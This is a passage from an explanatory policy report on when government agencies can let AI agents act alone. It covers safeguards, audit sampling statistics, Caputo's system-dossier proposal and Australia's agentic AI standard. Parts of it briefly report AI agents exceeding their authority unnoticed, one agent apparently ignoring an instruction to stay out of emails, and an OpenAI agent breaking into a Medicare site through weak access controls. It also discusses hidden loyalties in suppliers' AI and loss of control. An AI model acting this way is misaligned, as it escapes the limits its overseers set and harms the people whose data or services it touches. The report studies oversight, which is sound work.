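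Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* considers the more general danger that AI systems might operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, and it noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The agent incidents of summer 2026, which happened after the report appeared, strengthen the case that agents can exceed their authority unnoticed, but people could still shut the agents down once they found out.

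Gradual loss of control depends on how widely government offices rely on AI agents. If one planning office becomes dependent on its agents, it can borrow staff from the next city, but not if every office in the country is equally dependent.

### Remedies that conflict

An automatic pause could slow an exchange of fire between two automated armies if both governments agreed to it in advance. It would do nothing against a coup, because the leaders could wait out even a five-month pause. Keeping soldiers and officials in positions where they can refuse orders would make a coup harder, but they would be too slow to intercept a missile.

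Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would keep a hidden loyalty in one company's AI from affecting the whole army, and it would make a bad supplier easier to replace. But it might also make escalation harder to predict, because the systems would react to one another in combinations that no supplier had tested.

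To avoid dependence, a government would also have to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. It would have to pay them even when it didn't need them, and give them enough real cases to stay in practice. A finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut these jobs first, since it would pay for them every year but see the benefit only in an emergency.

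## Under what conditions could an AI system be left to act alone?

Most tasks that governments want to give AI systems are too small to cause a catastrophe, but a family can still lose its home because of a mistake in one. An agency therefore needs a way to decide which tasks a system may handle alone. Scholars of public administration have mostly proposed sorting tasks by difficulty.

### Sorting tasks by difficulty

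In 2019 Justin Bullock, who helped introduce the term artificial discretion, sorted tasks by complexity and by uncertainty, meaning how often cases depart from the usual pattern. In his view, AI should dominate where both are low, and people where both are high. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, a summary of his article, gives student loan applications and red-light violations as examples of work that computers have taken over. Firefighters and police officers still use judgment in complicated emergencies.

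Young and colleagues compared artificial and human discretion on scale, cost and quality. They also worried about fairness, whether managers could control the system, and whether the public would accept it. An agency that looked only at scale and cost would have called Robodebt a success, because the software handled far more cases than officials could.

In *Risk Management in the AI Era*, Bullock and Young (2020) advise managers to base AI's role on how much discretion a task needs. They would automate tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing permits. AI would only advise on placing children in foster care, which needs more discretion. It would gather and simplify information in emergency response, which needs the most.

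AI can still go wrong on simple tasks. Nzobonimpa argues in *Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty* that AI can treat people unfairly even in routine work, and classes answering the public's questions as a simple task. New York's MyCity chatbot was answering such questions when it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

A more serious weakness is that a task's difficulty indicates how likely a mistake is, but is a poor guide to how much harm the mistake would do. A computer can easily count three missed appointments and cancel a family's benefit, but the family may then be unable to pay its rent. Similarly, the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier only has to follow a written rule, even though closing the barrier is part of an emergency response.

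Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion*, asks instead which decisions must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. He favours a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them. His approach gives more weight to harm, but almost every benefit decision involves somebody's rights, including approvals that nobody wants to delay.

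### What a mistake would cost

An agency can judge the harm by asking whether it could undo a mistake in time. A family can probably cope if its payment stops on Monday and resumes on Wednesday, but after two months it may have lost its flat. Whether a mistake can be undone therefore depends partly on how quickly somebody notices it. The unlawful cancellations under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework lasted 27 months, so being able to repay people did little for those who had needed the money for food.

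The agency also has to ask what harm a delay would cause, and to whom. A delay in stopping a computer worm harms everyone on the network. If a delay only means that the agency must employ more officials, automation may save money, but there is no emergency to justify skipping a check.

Finally, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. An agency can let the system make the decision that does less harm when it is wrong and leave the other to a person, as Finnish Customs may do when it lets a computer grant requests but not refuse them. But fraudsters may learn what the system approves, so the agency has to check some approvals too. People whose cases go to an official also wait longer, which is unfair if the system refers one nationality more often without good reason.

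### Lessons from delegating to agencies

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies whose work they can't fully understand. In a 2025 paper, Caputo looked for lessons in how American law handles this. He focused on when people could let AI systems help govern AI itself, for example by setting the level of risk at which a developer must test a model more thoroughly.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people might likewise reserve some questions for themselves, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military. Agencies must also give their true reasons for their decisions and let the public comment on proposed rules. In Caputo's example of the risk threshold, an AI system could do the research and propose a figure, but an accountable person might still have to accept it.

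Reserved questions and public comment are easy to apply to benefits and permits, because they bind the people who write the system's instructions. A guiding principle gives less protection. A principle such as "Excuse lateness for good reason" leaves the system to decide nearly everything that matters to the tenant.

The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to transfer to an AI system, because a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining models' internal workings could eventually offer a better guarantee of true reasons than human agencies do. He calls his analysis preliminary and leaves precise rules for delegation to later work.

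### What each safeguard can stop

Narrow permissions are probably the most dependable safeguard, because they don't rely on the agent following instructions. An agent whose password opens only the tenant's file can't open the others, even if it forgets an instruction to stay out of them, as Summer Yue's email agent seems to have forgotten hers. But an agent with permission to pay benefits can still pay the wrong person. An agent may also find a weakness in the access controls, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare site.

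Limits on spending and volume cap the damage an agent can do. If an agent may refuse 100 claims a day and nobody checks its work for 30 days, it can wrongly refuse at most 3,000 claims. The agency can reduce that number by lowering the limit or checking sooner. Such limits don't help with rare mistakes. The Australian software made only about 36 unlawful cancellations a month, far below any limit an agency would have set.

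An automatic halt stops the system when something unusual happens, such as a sudden doubling of refusals. It works well against a bad update, but it won't catch a system that was wrong from its first day, because those errors will look normal. The agency also has to decide what happens during a halt. If a benefits system stops on payday, the safest course is usually to keep paying people what they received last time.

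Logs let investigators find everyone a mistake affected, and rollback restores the earlier records, which might reinstate 2,000 payments overnight. But neither prevents the first wrong payment, and rollback can't undo the distress of someone who has already received a frightening letter.

An appeal to a person can bring out facts that were never in the file. But appeals protect only people who know they can appeal and have the strength to do it. An agency can also settle one appeal after another without correcting the cause, as Robodebt showed. The agency could reduce this problem with a rule that stops the system if, for example, more than 20 of the last 100 appeals succeed.

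### A file on every system

Caputo's 2026 article proposes a legal framework to combine such safeguards. An American agency would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relied on in decisions or regulations. The dossier would describe the system's task and data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and the plan for monitoring it. It would also name the officials responsible and record whether human reviewers ever overruled the system. Agencies could write less about systems that do little harm.

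People challenging a decision could use gaps in the dossier as evidence in court. But a dossier can contain only the tests somebody thought of. In Australia, the penalty software continued to cancel payments unlawfully, and a dossier would have recorded that it passed its tests.

Caputo would also require a new process when an update materially changes a system. The agency would decide in advance how far approval rates could move before an update counted as material. A change in the factors that drive decisions, the groups affected or the type of model could also make an update material. After a material update, the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect. If the new model in effect applied a different rule, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for changing a rule.

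This would have helped in the earlier example, where an update made a model stricter about medical evidence. But to detect the change, the agency would have needed its supplier to announce the update, and would then have had to run both versions on the same cases.

Under what Caputo calls deference to audit, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had carried out the required audits and independent auditors had confirmed this. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This approach would reward agencies for testing their systems, but a family on benefits can seldom afford an expert to find the flaw. The presumption should never extend to whether the rule itself is lawful, which courts are well able to judge.

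If a challenge to a faulty system succeeded, cancelling every decision the system had made could leave millions of people waiting, including many it had treated correctly. Caputo would often let the decisions stand while the agency corrected the fault, but he accepts that a court may have to set them aside if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

### What Australia asks of its agencies

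Australia already has a standard for government AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (DTA, 2026). The DTA published it on 4 June, fifteen days before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site. The addendum covers agents that the government itself uses, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agent. It offers best-practice guidance, which the DTA expects agencies to apply.

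Some of the DTA's requirements for AI agents use the word "must". The DTA tells agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent takes several steps by itself, and to keep a human in or on the loop. Under its section on design, agencies must also narrow each agent's task and access, build in fail-safes such as automatic rollback, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Before and during use, agencies must test how agents handle unexpected situations and monitor whether the agents stay within their permitted scope.

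Other measures are only recommendations, including human approval for high-impact tools and the DTA's proposal for a central control tower like the UAE's. The DTA also warns that an AI agent may keep its access after an agency stops using it.

The standard covers most of the known safeguards, but parts of it are hard to reconcile. Its oversight requirement mentions only humans in or on the loop, while the Digital Transformation Agency's background page also lists a mode in which people audit and sample the results afterwards. The same page recommends prior approval for entitlements without distinguishing grants from refusals, so an official might have to approve even an award to a tenant that nobody disputes. Agencies also choose their own criteria for success, so two agencies could follow the standard and accept very different error rates.

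### How many checks are enough?

An agency that relies on sampling needs to know how much a clean sample proves. Suppose a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and an auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are correct is:

**0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%**

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the agency can be about 95% confident that the system's true error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate close to that. A system with a 1% error rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. When every check is clean, dividing three by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate.

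| Checks without a mistake | Error rate could still be about | Possible mistakes in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000 decisions requires checking about 300,000 decisions and finding no mistakes. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one official almost 30 years. A single mistake among the first 300 decisions would raise the upper limit on the error rate estimated from that sample from 1% to about 1.6%.

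Random samples also often miss mistakes that affect few people. Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 1,000 applicants with an unusual kind of pension, out of a million decisions. A sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. If only 5% of decisions are refusals, the sample will contain about 15, and even if all 15 are correct, 18% of all refusals could still be wrong. The agency should therefore draw separate samples of refusals and of unusual cases.

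After a material update, the agency has to start a new sample, however large the earlier one was. Caputo proposes estimating error rates from appeals as well as samples. This would help because people with unusual circumstances may report mistakes that a random check misses.

### Four tasks compared

The table shows how these tests apply to four tasks, assuming the agency has already tested the system and has the legal power to let it act.

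| Task | Choice left to the system | Harm from waiting | Harm from a mistake | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a flood gate | Almost none | Possibly a flood | A blocked port or a flooded city | The system acts, with staff ready to repair faults |
| Isolating an infected server | Some | The infection spreads within minutes | A service is down until staff reconnect it | The system acts, except on essential servers |
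| Granting a routine permit | Little | The applicant loses days or weeks | Usually small, but may affect neighbours | The system grants, and a person decides refusals |
| Cancelling a family's benefit | Often a good deal | The agency may overpay for a few weeks | The family may lose its home | A person decides while payments continue |

The flood gate can be left to act alone because people chose in advance the water level at which it closes. But the agency could never sample 300,000 storms, so it has to rely on careful engineering. A system that chose its own closing level would need a separate justification.

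For the infected server, a limit on how many servers the agent can isolate would work badly. If the agent could isolate only five before asking permission, a worm as fast as Slammer might use up the limit in less than a minute. A better limit depends on what each server does. The agent could disconnect any server the office can manage without for a day, but would need approval to cut off hospital records or benefit payments. The agency would have to list which servers need approval before an attack, and have someone on call at night. An attacker might also fake an infection to make the agent shut down a healthy service, so staff must be able to reconnect it quickly.

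Even routine permits differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. A city can withdraw permission for a market stall, but it can't restore a historic house demolished under a mistaken permit. It could let an AI system grant stall permits immediately and delay others for two weeks so that neighbours could object. An official would still decide on demolition permits.

Continuing to pay a benefit until a person approves its cancellation costs money. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 cancellations, 100 of them wrong, and officials need two weeks to review them. At €300 a week per family, the agency pays €540,000 during the review to the 900 families no longer entitled to the benefit. If the officials catch half the mistakes, the agency spends €10,800 for each of the 50 families they spare, plus the officials' wages and minus whatever it recovers. That may well be worth paying to prevent an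 eviction, but the case for review depends on officials having few enough files to examine each one properly.

### Would the limits last?

Supporters of automation can object that so many limits would remove the speed that made it attractive. For permits, the loss need not be large. If 1,000 applications each take ten days and the system grants 800 immediately, the average wait falls to two days, even if officials still need ten days for the rest. Waiting for human approval does more harm in cyber defence, where even a few minutes can be too long, but the tests already favour letting the system act alone there.

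The paperwork is a stronger objection. Caputo replies that an agency could reuse one audit for many decisions, which would lower the cost of each. That works for a national benefits agency, but a town that issues 200 permits a year could not complete even 300 checks in that time. It would have to share results with other towns that used the same system and instructions.

Strict limits may also weaken over time. An agency might promise that officials will approve every decision during a trial, then drop the approvals because the officials rarely object. Relaxing a limit can be right if the system has proved reliable, but the officials may have objected rarely only because they weren't reading the decisions carefully. Governments also relax safety requirements because they can't meet them in time, as the Dutch did with the Maeslant barrier's reliability target and the EU did when it postponed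 its rules for high-risk AI.

One remedy is to put an end date on the system's permission to act alone, rather than on the limits to it. The permission would lapse after two years unless the agency produced new evidence and an independent body renewed it. The agency would have to argue for continuing, and if it did nothing, people would go back to making the decisions.

But *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and money already spent make the delegation harder to revoke. An independent body would hesitate to refuse renewal if nobody in the permit office still knew how to issue a permit. The agency could catch a loss of skills early by switching the system off for a week each year and having its staff do the work.
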